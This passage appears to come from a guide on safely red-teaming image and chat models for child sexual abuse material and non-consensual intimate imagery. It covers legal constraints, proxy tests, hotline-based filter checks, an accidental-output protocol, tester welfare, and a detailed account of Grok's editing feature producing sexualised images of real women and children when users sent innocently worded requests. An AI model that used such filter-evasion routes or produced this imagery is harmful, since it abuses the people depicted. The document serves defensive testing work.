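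A red teamer who deliberately asks for CSAM is in the user's position in these scenarios, the one with the most legal risk. German law exempts some handling of the material when it serves only official or professional duties. A tester might try to rely on that exemption, but doing so without asking a prosecutor first would be risky.

The study also points to a reason why a developer thinking only about liability might avoid testing. Assistance requires intent, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that conditional intent is enough. In German law, this roughly means seeing that a result is possible and accepting it. A developer whose tests reveal that a model can make CSAM has seen the possibility, so releasing the model without a repair looks worse than it would have without the test. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also say that content moderation is one of the factors that may affect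 liability, and a developer that has tested and repaired its filters has better evidence that it took the problem seriously.

Australia's federal criminal code already has a provision similar to the British scheme. It gives a defence to certain online child abuse material offences for scientific, medical or educational research that a minister has approved in writing, provided the conduct is of public benefit and does not extend beyond what is of public benefit. The provision predates generative AI. The states also have their own offences, so an approved researcher would still need advice on state law.

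None of these permissions applies outside the country that grants it. An American company with a British authorisation could test lawfully in London, but if the London team sent an output from a successful test to engineers in California so that they could repair the model, both the team and the engineers might be committing a US federal crime. The London team could instead describe the failure in words or send each filter's scores, but the engineers would then have to repair the model without seeing the output.

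## Testing for child abuse imagery without producing it

Developers who can't lawfully ask a model for CSAM can still test much of what would have to go wrong before a user received it. In a service that filters both requests and outputs, the service has to accept the request, the model has to draw the illegal image, and the output filter has to miss it. For each abusive request:

**P(failure) = P(service accepts the request) × P(model then produces CSAM) × P(output filter then misses it)**

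Without generating any images, a developer can measure how often its service accepts requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and a hotline can help it estimate how often the output filter misses CSAM. But few people outside law enforcement are legally allowed to measure directly how often the model would produce it. Developers therefore use proxy tests on lawful material.

A cautious developer can also assume that the model always produces CSAM when asked. If the request filter passes 1% of abusive requests, the output filter misses 2% of abuse images, and the two fail independently, at most 0.02% of abusive requests succeed. The failures may not be independent, because a request vague enough to pass the first filter may lead to an image ambiguous enough to pass the second. In the worst case, 1% of abusive requests would succeed. In an open release, users can remove both filters,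 so only the model's own behaviour matters.

### Testing refusals with the generator switched off

A red team can write the kinds of requests an offender might make and run them through the request filter alone. If the team has disconnected the image generator, a request that the filter wrongly accepts produces no image. A tester who sends the same request to a live model can't be sure the model will refuse, and Thorn warns that even attempting to generate CSAM may break local law.

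The method also works for a chatbot that passes requests to a separate image model. The team can replace the image model with a dummy that records what it receives. But the method can't test a refusal that the developer has trained into the image model itself, because the tester would have to run the model to learn whether it refuses.

Refusal tests are particularly useful for purple teaming. After the blue team changes the filter, the red team can attack it with new requests the same day, because neither round of testing can produce an illegal image. The team can also submit harmless requests, such as the swimming club's, to check for false refusals.

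The results depend on how realistic the requests are. Kale and colleagues note that red teamers' prompts may not reflect what offenders do, and they encourage companies to share data on adversarial prompts through trusted organisations. A refusal test also can't show what the model would generate from an innocent-sounding request. Thorn's scheme for assessing image models has a separate category for those that inadvertently produce CSAM without explicit prompting. Even a perfect request filter would not stop such models from producing it.

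### Testing the components separately

Component testing breaks the prohibited image into parts that a developer may be able to test lawfully. Thorn suggests assessing whether a model can produce adult sexual content and whether it can produce depictions of children. The inference is:

1. The model can depict children.
2. The model can depict adult sexual content.
3. Image models can combine concepts that they have seen only separately in training.
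4. So developers should treat the model as capable of producing CSAM.

Thorn writes that if a model readily produces both components and combines concepts well, this "may indicate" a high propensity to produce CSAM, but researchers are still working out when and how models combine what they have learned.

Developers can check whether a model can depict children by making ordinary requests. They need to test without the service's filters, which may block images of children that the model itself can draw well. A model's inability to draw children offers little protection if users can upload a child's photograph for editing or fine-tune the model, because they can then supply what it lacks.

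Testing for adult sexual content carries more risk, because the person in the image may look under 18 and the tester may then have made illegal material by accident. A model that can't produce pornography might still produce CSAM, which also includes lewd images without sexual activity. A model might produce such images without having been trained on pornography.

Experiments support the claim about combining concepts, but they used harmless concepts, and how readily a model combines concepts depends on its training data. The conclusion is therefore a precaution and does not establish what the model can do. It also gives no failure rate, so it can't show which of two models is safer if both can produce the two components.

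Component testing is most useful early, while a developer can still change the training data. Thorn advises developers of open models to keep children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. If a blue team removes one component to fix the model, the red team can check whether the model still depicts it. If both components remain, the red team can assume that the model can produce CSAM and focus on the other safeguards.

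### Two experiments with eyeglasses

Two groups of researchers tested concept fusion with eyeglasses as the harmless stand-in. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing children from the training data would stop a model from drawing a child wearing glasses. The researchers chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers see that person as a child. The researchers included Elissa Redmiles, whose preliminary results featured in the debate over whether developers need to attack their models.

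The researchers first compared more than 20 automated methods of finding children in captioned images. The best method caught 93.9% of the images of children in a sample from CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images. It also flagged 35% of the images without children, which developers would lose from their training data. On LAION-Face, a larger and less carefully edited dataset, the same method caught only 87.3%. A more accurate method existed for LAION-Face, but they estimated it would take 11,920 days to run.

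After filtering, about 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. The researchers trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered datasets, then paid people to judge whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses.

Twelve requests to the filtered CC3M model were enough to give a 95% chance of at least one such image, and nine were enough for the filtered LAION-Face model. If 12 is the smallest number that reaches 95%, the CC3M model produced the unwanted combination in about 22% to 24% of requests, even though filtering had removed almost 94% of the images of children.

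Filtering made the children in the images look much older. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with seven or eight for the unfiltered models. An attack success rate that records only whether an image shows a child would miss this difference. It would also hide the fact that raters sometimes disagreed about whether an image showed a child wearing glasses.

Filtering also had side effects. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models drew older-looking women when asked for a "mother". A purple team that tried this repair would need to test for lost abilities as well as false refusals. A more drastic filter might work better but would remove more of the model's abilities. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model that could not draw people at all after its developers removed images of people from its training data.

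To find out what a perfect filter would achieve, the researchers tested an existing image model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's release. They couldn't get the model to draw the character with prompts alone. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

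The study of child images leaves some doubt about concept fusion. The filter for children may have missed some who wore glasses, so the model may have learned the combination directly. Kale and colleagues ruled this out in a smaller experiment. They trained models on 4,000 face photographs of blonde people without glasses and between 64 and 4,000 of people who wore glasses but weren't blonde, so no training image showed a blonde person in glasses.

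The share of outputs showing the combination rose from about 0.1% with 750 images of people in glasses to 1.5% with 1,000.

A red team could easily misjudge a model just below this threshold. At a rate of 0.1%, a tester who generated 1,000 images would have about a 37% chance of never seeing the combination, and might conclude the model couldn't produce it. Kale and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model produces something under ordinary conditions, from capability, what someone can get it to produce. When they tried a stronger probe, they found much higher capability, even with fewer examples. The sharp threshold concerns propensity, so a developer can't treat 750 images as a safe amount to leave in the data. They still think partial cleaning may be effective, though they say the bar is high.

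### From eyeglasses to the real harm

Both groups used much less training data than the developers of a large commercial model would. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to produce the unwanted combination more easily because they generalise better. They also note that a filter that catches 94% of child images would still leave millions in a dataset of billions. Their results are consistent with this expectation, since the model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer requests. But the filter also missed a larger share of the children in that dataset, so size may not explain the difference.

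The exact threshold that Kale and colleagues found is less likely to carry over to commercial models. They measured it using small images of faces and one pair of features, and they leave open how it changes as models grow. They note that earlier research also found a sharp threshold, so such thresholds may be common, but a developer can't predict from this where one would fall in a commercial model. A commercial service also has other safeguards, whereas Creţu and colleagues tested data filtering alone.

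Drawing conclusions about real CSAM is even harder. Glasses change a small part of a face, and the people in the experiments' images were clothed. CSAM can involve bodies and poses, and may not show a face at all. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their stand-in.

A model that can't draw a child wearing glasses may still be able to produce CSAM, even if glasses are the easier test, because the result also depends on the model's training data. A model trained on a great deal of pornography and very few pictures of glasses might fail the glasses test and still produce abuse imagery. The test can also err the other way, since a model may combine children with glasses easily but draw bodies poorly. If a model can draw a child wearing glasses, that is a good reason for caution, but if it can't, that is much weaker evidence of safety.

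Developers could reduce this uncertainty by testing several lawful stand-ins of increasing difficulty, including some with whole bodies and unusual poses. If results on easier combinations predicted those on harder ones, developers would have more reason to trust the method, though only an authorised team could check whether the results also hold for CSAM. Creţu and colleagues caution that more complex stand-ins might require larger training datasets, because the unfiltered model has to be able to draw the combination.

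Even lawful stand-ins can raise ethical problems. Creţu and colleagues used public photographs of three child actors to test whether filtering stops a model from reproducing a particular child's likeness. They found that filtering had no significant effect. They did not publish the images or the children's names, relied on their own raters, and said they would delete the models. They wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, and wrote that ideally they would have sought consent from each child and parent.

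### Checking the output filter through a hotline

A developer can't collect CSAM to test its output filter, but a hotline already holds confirmed images. Kale and colleagues write that hotlines can give limited, secure access to the material to organisations that build detection technology. The safest arrangement would probably be for the developer to send its classifier to the hotline, which would run it on confirmed images and return only the totals.

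Suppose the hotline runs the classifier on 5,000 images and the classifier misses 100. The miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. The developer can measure false alarms itself with lawful pictures, such as family photos at the beach.

The miss rate applies only to images like those the hotline used. Many of those may be photographs or images from older models, and the filter may perform differently on a new model's output. The hotline can't generate samples from the new model to find out. Nor did anyone choose the images for their ability to get past this filter, so the miss rate is of little use in predicting how the filter would perform against an offender who adapts. Kale and colleagues add that CSAM classifiers have no public benchmark, which makes it hard to compare different companies' filters.

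Many companies already use such classifiers. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance also called the Technology Coalition, reports in its *Annual transparency report 2025* that 41 members have image classifiers, up from 13 in 2022. It also reports that 48 members receive feedback from law enforcement or hotlines. That feedback helps companies improve their reports but does not necessarily include a measured miss rate.

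The main drawback for a purple team is the wait for results, which Thorn's engineers already experience when they improve their classifiers. The blue team could save time by sending several versions of a repaired filter at once. The hotline should then choose the best version using one set of images and measure its miss rate on another.

### Audits that produce no image

Testers may eventually be able to check whether a model can produce child abuse imagery without generating a finished picture. Many image generators start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Kale and colleagues suggest developing audits that work before this process is complete. They also suggest studying a model's internal workings to find and weaken the parts that let it combine adult sexual content with children.

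Such audits could let a platform check thousands of uploaded models without exposing anyone to abuse imagery. A red team could use them to find a dangerous capability, and a purple team could run the same audit before and after a repair.

These methods aren't ready for that use. According to Kale and colleagues, nobody has explored how to audit a model's internal workings for the ability to produce CSAM. Most techniques for identifying concepts inside image models require generating images. To check that an audit works, researchers would also need models known to produce CSAM, and looking for such models could expose researchers to legal risk. Stopping an audit partway through generation might also raise legal questions if the unfinished image were already recognisable.

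For now, a clean result from an image-free audit would be weak evidence that a model is safe. Platforms can compare uploaded files with hashes of models built to make CSAM, but this identifies only exact copies of models already found, so developers can't use it to determine whether a new model is safe.

### Confirming a repair without repeating the failure

Thorn recommends that after each round of red teaming, the new version of a model be less able to produce harmful content from the same request. If the original output was CSAM, checking this directly would mean trying to produce it again, so the blue team has to use its records to identify which safeguard failed, then test the repair lawfully.

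| What failed | How to test the repair | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The request filter accepted an abusive request | Replay the request with the generator disconnected, then try new requests | What the model would draw if a request got through |
| The output filter gave the image too low a score | Ask a hotline to run the old and new filters on confirmed images | How well the new filter recognises this model's output |
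| A feature bypassed the output filter | Tell the filter to block a harmless test picture, then send the picture through every feature | How well the filter recognises CSAM |
| The model produced something the developer thought it couldn't | Test components and harmless stand-ins on the old and new models | Whether the new model can still produce CSAM |

A bypassed filter is the easiest failure to check for because the content of the image doesn't matter. If the team sets the filter to block a picture of a teapot and the editing feature still returns the teapot, the feature isn't properly connected to the filter.

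If an output filter missed an image, that image may also be useful for testing the repaired filter. If the company has reported the image to a hotline, the hotline might be able to run the repaired filter on it and return the score. This would show whether the filter now catches that image, but the team would need results from many other images to estimate the miss rate.

Repairs to the model itself are the hardest to confirm. Retraining from scratch without the harmful data is the most reliable method, according to Kale and colleagues, but it can be too expensive. Cheaper methods try to remove a concept from a trained model, but they are vulnerable to adversarial prompts and can offer only probabilistic guarantees of removal.

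Suppose such a repair reduces a model's success rate on a harmless stand-in from 20% to 1%. This is good evidence that the repair changed how the model combines those concepts, but the developer can't say that it reduced the risk of CSAM by 95%. The developer should report the stand-in result separately from the refusal and hotline tests instead of merging them into one attack success rate. If the developer can't retrain or otherwise repair the model, Thorn advises offering it only through a hosted service, where the developer can keep filters in place and prevent downloads.

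### When a test produces illegal material by accident

Proxy tests can produce CSAM even when nobody asks for it. The Technology Coalition advises companies to set up procedures for this before testing begins, and Thorn recommends documenting them and training the testers. A workable protocol has five steps:

1. **Stop the test.** The tester halts any automated run and does not repeat the request to see whether the same thing happens again.
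2. **Restrict access.** Nobody makes extra copies or sends the image to colleagues. The company limits access to the few people who need it to meet its legal duties.
3. **Record the circumstances.** The team notes the request, the model version, the settings and each filter's score, so that the blue team can investigate without seeing the image.
4. **Report it.** A trained member of staff, with legal advice, reports the material to NCMEC or the relevant authority in another country.
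5. **Preserve what the law requires.** The company stores the required material securely for the legal period (a year in the United States), then deletes it.

Thorn notes that US reporting and preservation duties apply to providers of electronic communication or remote computing services. A developer that isn't sure whether it is one should ask a lawyer before testing, because a tester who finds an illegal image can't wait while the company works out whether to keep it.

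Stopping at the first illegal image limits what the team can learn about the failure rate. If that image appears on the 400th attempt, the simplest estimate of the rate is 1 in 400. But if the attempts are independent and equally likely to fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 110. Even so, one illegal image is enough to justify a repair.

#### The reporting template

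An ordinary report to NCMEC could lead investigators to look for an offender when the image came from an employee's safety test. Members of the Tech Coalition that build AI models have therefore created a separate reporting template for CSAM produced during red teaming. Companies use it to explain that the image came from testing and that there is no typical suspect or victim, which helps NCMEC and the police decide which reports need urgent attention. Even without a typical victim, the image may resemble a real child.

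The template standardises the paperwork, but it doesn't protect testers from prosecution. Its value also depends on companies keeping test results separate when they publish their figures. The Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* recommends that developers report red-teaming results separately from user activity and state how much CSAM they found in training data. This would help prevent the kind of confusion that NCMEC's single checkbox caused.

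Even separate figures need context, including the number of attempts. The Technology Coalition points out that a company may report more failures because it has started testing more thoroughly. If regulators or journalists treat every increase as proof of a worse model, companies will have a reason to test less.

### Protecting the testers

Lawful substitutes reduce testers' exposure to abuse images, but the work can still harm them. Someone who writes requests for a refusal test may spend hours thinking like an offender without seeing any images. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) quotes one red teamer who suggested "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work" as a motto.

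Gillespie and colleagues warn that this work can cause moral injury, a form of distress from acting against one's own moral code. A tester may know that the work protects children and still feel guilty about what she has had to imagine. They compare this with undercover policing, in which officers who regularly break rules for a good cause can lose their sense of self.

There is little direct evidence about how often red teamers suffer such harm. Gillespie and colleagues cite a study in which red teamers, content moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological challenges, but much of their argument relies on research into moderators, which documents post-traumatic stress disorder and symptoms that last long after the work ends. The comparison with moderators is strongest for testers who repeatedly see abusive or violent material, and much weaker for those who look at pictures of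 people in glasses. It may understate the strain on testers who have to invent abusive requests, which moderators don't do.

Companies can reduce testers' exposure by choosing the least distressing test that answers the question. They can also automate some attacks, blur images during review, warn testers about the content, and let them take breaks or refuse particular topics. Thorn recommends organised psychological support and training about child sexual abuse, and says companies should check that outside testing firms also provide support.

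Few studies show how well these measures work for red teamers. Kale and colleagues say that finding out would require research with companies and testing firms, which may have little incentive to take part. Automation can't fully replace human testers, who are still needed to explore the unusual requests to which image models are particularly vulnerable. Gillespie and colleagues add that automation may make the remaining human work less visible and draw money away from the people who do it.

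Offering support doesn't guarantee that testers will use it. They may worry about their jobs or have targets that leave no time for therapy, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from speaking about their working conditions. Monitoring testers' moods may help identify someone in difficulty, but it can also become workplace surveillance. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people who don't ask for help may still need it, yet organisers of some red-teaming events have concluded that an event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call.

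Research on moderators suggests that support from people in similar roles is among the most effective forms of help. A company can provide this fairly easily for a permanent team by giving testers time to talk to one another. Contractors who work alone for several clients are harder to support, especially if each client forbids them to discuss the work with anyone else.

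## Testing for intimate images of adults made without consent

A tester who finds a sexual image of a child in a model's output knows that the safeguards have failed. Intimate images of adults are harder to judge because the same image can be made with or without consent. For example, a woman who sells pictures of herself might ask an editing service to replace her dress with lingerie, and her former partner might later upload the same photograph with the same request. The service may return the same picture both times, but the second is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

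No filter can detect consent, so the service has to adopt a policy on it. The service can refuse every intimate picture of an identifiable person, ask for proof of consent, or trust the user. Testers therefore need to examine identity, uploaded photographs and editing requests as well as nudity.

The strictest policy, refusing every request to undress an identifiable person, may turn away fewer legitimate users than it seems to. If a service receives 10,000 such requests and the person has agreed in 500 of them, refusing them all causes 500 false refusals and prevents 9,500 abusive images. A filter that blocked all nudity would prevent the same abuse, but it would also refuse painters, doctors and novelists whose pictures show no identifiable person.

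### The law on making, sharing and supplying

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers realistic AI-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries". If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person shown is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

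The Act punishes publishing an image or threatening to publish one, but not making one. An American red team that keeps its outputs private therefore doesn't commit this offence, though it could still be sued or break state law if it used a stranger's photograph.

Under Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is also an offence to make, adapt or supply a "generator of purported intimate images", which can be a program or an online service. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison. It depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant supplied the generator to create such images. Directors and managers who consented to the offence are liable along with the company.

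An app that advertises undressing clearly qualifies. A general photo editor probably doesn't at launch, but it seems more likely to qualify if the company learns that many users are undressing people with it and changes nothing. A company whose product qualifies has a defence if it can prove that it "took all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the person's consent. The Act doesn't list those steps. Records of test attacks, fixes and repeat tests would be natural evidence, while a red-team report that the company ignored would help the prosecution.

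The Act has separate defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the security services, and for Ofcom and people who help with its online safety work. A company's red team that adapts a model to undress people might rely on the crime-prevention defence, but the wording doesn't mention safety testing. The planned technology testing defence, which also covers NCII, still needs regulations.

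An EU ban on AI systems that make NCII or CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it covers systems designed to make this material and systems whose lack of reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards makes such outputs "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". A red team can test reproducibility by repeating a successful attack and recording how often it works.

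### Whose pictures, and how undressed

Testers can use synthetic faces or photographs of adults who have agreed to take part. Synthetic faces are cheap to produce, and no participant has to see a sexual image of themselves. But they can't show how well a service protects real people, because a synthetic person has no name to look up and no account to match against the uploader's. A synthetic face may also resemble a real person by chance.

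Using images of consenting adults makes the test more realistic. Each participant should know what kinds of image the team will try to make, who will see them, when the team will delete them and how to withdraw. Hired models are a better choice than the company's own staff, who may find it hard to refuse a manager. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is a further reason to keep careful records. It creates new offences on taking and copying intimate photographs, which had not come into force by July 2026. Under these offences, whether a person's belief in consent is reasonable depends partly on the steps they took to check.

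With a participant's consent, a team can also run a proxy test, such as asking the service to turn the participant's coat into a T-shirt, and then run the real test on the same person and model. The team can compare the results to learn how well the proxy predicts the failure. This comparison is impossible for CSAM, so developers must infer the result from component testing. A proxy that works for adults might still fail for children, because services often have extra safeguards for them.

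Public figures and private people need separate tests. A model may have learned a celebrity's face from its training data, so a user can request that person by name, and the developer can block a list of names. A model usually hasn't learned a private person's face, so an abuser has to supply a photograph, and the person's name is usually not on the list. A service that blocks sexual images of every celebrity may therefore still produce them from a photograph of a private person. Testers can check the name block with the image generator disconnected, which avoids creating a sexual image of someone without their consent.

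Image editing needs its own test even if the same model also generates new images. The tester has to judge whether the result still looks like the person in the upload, because an edit that changes the face does that person less harm. Improving the likeness makes an editor more useful for ordinary photos, but also more dangerous when someone uses it to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Testers should also judge the final image after a series of edits, because small changes can add up to an intimate image.

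A pass or fail grade doesn't show how undressed the person is. The American definition of an intimate image centres on nudity and sexual conduct, while the British one can include images of a person in underwear. Swimwear is harder to judge, because a bikini is ordinary in a holiday photograph but humiliating when a stranger adds it to a picture of a woman at work. If graders record whether the person is nude, in underwear, in swimwear, or clothed but in a sexual pose, the developer can apply each country's law or its own policy to the same results.

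The harmless requests in the test should include some from the people a strict filter would inconvenience most. A surgeon may want to illustrate breast reconstruction, an art teacher may want a reclining nude in the style of Titian, and an adult performer may want better lighting in her own pictures. Refusing the performer is a false refusal only if the service allows adult content. Many companies don't allow it, and they should count refusals of requests like hers separately from refusals of requests like the surgeon's and the teacher's.

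### One editing feature, attacked and repaired

Suppose a company plans to add a button that lets users change any photograph by typing an instruction. Its red team decides to test for misuse by someone who has one ordinary photograph of a former partner. The team hires 50 adults and tries 20 times to use the feature to undress each of them in a photograph. Of the 1,000 attempts, 30 succeed.

The 30 successful attacks are only 3% of attempts, but they involve 12 of the 50 people. An offender who can keep trying could therefore make nude images of about a quarter of them. The rate per person is a better measure of the danger to a victim than the rate per attempt. The red team's work ends once it has reported both rates, the exact version tested and the route each attack took.

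In a purple team, the defenders would review each failure with the testers. They might find that the request filter passed most of the 30 requests because they contained no sexual words. They might also find that the output filter detected only full nudity. Lowering the output filter's threshold everywhere would block the art teacher. The team could instead lower it only for edits of photographs with a recognisable face, or refuse requests to remove clothing from such photographs.

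The red team then attacks the repaired feature using 50 new participants, because the blue team has studied pictures of the first group. Suppose the attacks now succeed against two of the 50.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| People the testers managed to undress | 12 of 50 (24%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 14% to 37% | 1% to 13% |

The repair almost certainly helped, but the data are still consistent with the service undressing one person in eight. More attempts on the same people would barely reduce that uncertainty, so the team would have to recruit more participants. The team would also rerun the requests from the surgeon and the art teacher.

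The team might also suggest letting people edit only photographs from their own accounts. That would make some attacks harder regardless of how well the filters worked, but it would remove part of what the company wants to sell. A manager has to decide whether to make the change.

### When the person might be under 18

If the person in a photograph might be a child, an undressed image of them could be CSAM, which the participant's consent can't make lawful.

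Participants should therefore prove their age and also look clearly adult. A 19-year-old who could pass for 15 is unsuitable, even though she can consent. Synthetic faces have no true age, so testers should use only those that nobody would take for a teenager.

The service still has to handle young-looking faces correctly. Testers can disconnect the image generator and record whether the service refuses the request, or test the age estimator alone on ordinary clothed photographs they have permission to use.

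The company's choice of age limit strongly affects how often the service misclassifies people. Suppose the estimator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. With a limit of 18, it would classify a 16-year-old as an adult about 31% of the time. With a limit of 25, this would fall to about 1%, but the service would wrongly treat a 22-year-old as too young about 77% of the time. The higher limit is easy to defend for requests to undress someone, because the service should refuse most of the blocked requests anyway. It would be clearly unreasonable for harmless edits such as removing red-eye.

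If a test produces an image of someone who may be a child, the team should follow its procedure for accidental CSAM without first debating the person's age.

### What Grok's editing features did

The best-documented failure of such a feature involved Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. The main public record is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law. Users could reach Grok through a chatbot built into the social network X, a separate app and website, and an account called @Grok, which replied to posts on X. Pictures @Grok made in a public thread were public by default.

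@Grok began making images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a new model that was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including those that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's own website to edit the picture.

Within days, users were making sexualised pictures of real women and children. Many of the requests went to @Grok and used seemingly innocent words. The companies said "adversarial users" were deliberately getting round the safeguards. On 28 December, @Grok posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16.

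The commissioner found that the problem occurred mainly through @Grok, which had been able to edit pictures for about eight months, and that the new button increased the risk. News coverage often attributed the problem to the button alone. A team that tested only the button would have missed the main source of the problem.

### How many images there were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports gave a lower estimate of 1.8 million for nearly the same period. The commissioner took no position on the volume but was satisfied that NCII and CSAM were present.

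Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of these people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. About 2% of all the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger.

None of these figures is a count of illegal images. A person in "minimal attire" may be wearing a bikini, some users edited pictures of themselves, and an 18-year-old is an adult. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 CSAM images, treating an estimate of sexualised images as a minimum count of illegal ones. Even a much smaller number of illegal images would be a very large failure, because the estimates cover less than two weeks.

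The companies' own data add little. By 6 March 2026, X had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII in response to reports from Canadian users. xAI said it could not reliably produce a breakdown for its separate app.

### What the companies assessed before release

The companies told the commissioner that they had filters on requests and outputs, hash lists of known CSAM, and rules against pornographic depictions of people. They had also carried out privacy impact assessments, which are written reviews of how a product could harm people through their personal information.

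X's assessment covered the image model that xAI introduced in December 2024. X didn't add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026, after the scandal. xAI assessed Grok in general but not @Grok, reasoning that the account was only another way to reach existing functions. The commissioner disagreed, because a picture in a public thread does a different kind of harm from one that stays in a private chat.

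xAI's assessment did anticipate that someone might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk because of the safeguards, and it didn't consider that large numbers of users might make them at once. X also said that it had carried out a security assessment when it built Grok into its platform.

None of the work the commissioner describes is a red-team exercise on photo editing. xAI may have run one privately, but if it did, the exercise either missed the failure or didn't lead to an adequate fix. The company has since said it is looking at expanding its pre-release evaluations.

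Staffing may have been part of the problem. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

### What changed, and how well it worked

On 8 January, 11 days after the companies began investigating, xAI stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. It also limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers and refined its filters. Limiting access can reduce the number of attempts and make users easier to trace, but it doesn't make a subscriber's attack less likely to succeed.

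X told the commissioner in March that these measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. AI Forensics found a steeper fall in the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire, from over half to nearly 10% by 13 and 14 January. The figures measure different things, and users' requests changed at the same time as the safeguards. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, xAI would have needed to run the same unseen attacks on both the old and new versions. The commissioner objected that X didn't give the total that had fallen by half, and that xAI gave no figures for its separate app.

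Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This kind of test is particularly clear because the user states that the person did not consent, which the system usually can't know.

By June, xAI had reported further measures, including better detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. The commissioner acknowledged them but said the companies had not shown that the measures worked.

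### What regulators have found

The Canadian commissioner concluded in June 2026 that both companies had broken privacy law by using people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. He rejected their argument that the users who typed the requests were mainly responsible. He recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could prove that the safeguards were sufficient, and that they undergo a yearly independent audit that includes statistics on effectiveness. The companies disputed the findings and refused the suspension but agreed to the audit. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) notes that the commissioner can't force them to comply.

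Ofcom, the British regulator, has not reached a decision in its investigation of X, which it opened on 12 January. It was still gathering evidence in October, when it narrowed the investigation to focus on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). One question is whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

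Ofcom also tested X and Grok in February and March, using accounts that its researchers controlled. It decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so it is investigating the platform that carried the images but not the company that built the model and was best placed to test it before release. The European Commission's case was also still open in early December.

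### Failed test or product policy?

Testers could have found some of the failures in an afternoon with a few consenting adults. Others were design decisions that the companies already knew about.

| What went wrong | Could a test before release have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Innocently worded requests produced sexualised images | Yes, by attacking the feature with varied wording |
| Output filters let the images through | Yes, by grading the results of those attacks |
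| The new model preserved faces better | Yes, by comparing edits from the old and new models |
| Very large numbers of people misused the feature at once | Partly, because a test gives a failure rate but not the demand |
| Technical blocks took 11 days or more | Partly, through a rehearsal with the moderators |
| Anyone could edit a stranger's photograph without a consent check | No test needed, since the companies knew they had no such check |
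| @Grok published its pictures by default | No test needed, since this was how the account worked |

Vergnolle mainly blames policy. She argues that the guardrails were missing because the company had removed them or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The companies blame users who got round safeguards that did exist. The January changes partly support her account, because xAI introduced new blocks within three weeks of launching the button and could presumably have delayed the launch by three weeks to build them first. But Grok went on making sexualised images, which suggests that the technical problem was real too and that a better policy would still have needed testing.

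The two kinds of failure also interact. A red team might find that 1% of attempts to undress someone succeed with each of two features. One that lets people edit only their own photographs might then produce a handful of abusive images, while one that puts an edit button on every picture on a social network could produce thousands.

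## Testing conversations: grooming, sexual role play and extortion

Suppose an adult asks a chatbot to polish a friendly message suggesting that a 13-year-old girl keep their chats private. The girl then pastes the message into the same chatbot and asks whether it is normal. The chatbot should refuse the adult and help the girl, although both sent it the same text. It has to judge each person's purpose, which the text alone doesn't show, just as an intimate picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

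Text and voice systems can harm children by helping an adult groom or extort them, or by behaving sexually or manipulatively towards a child user. Developers need to test for both, because a chatbot that refuses every request for help with grooming may still role-play as a teenager's boyfriend.

Testers have more legal freedom with text than with images, but they still need legal advice. American obscenity law can apply to text, for example, and Canada's definition of CSAM includes some written material.

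### Designing the conversations

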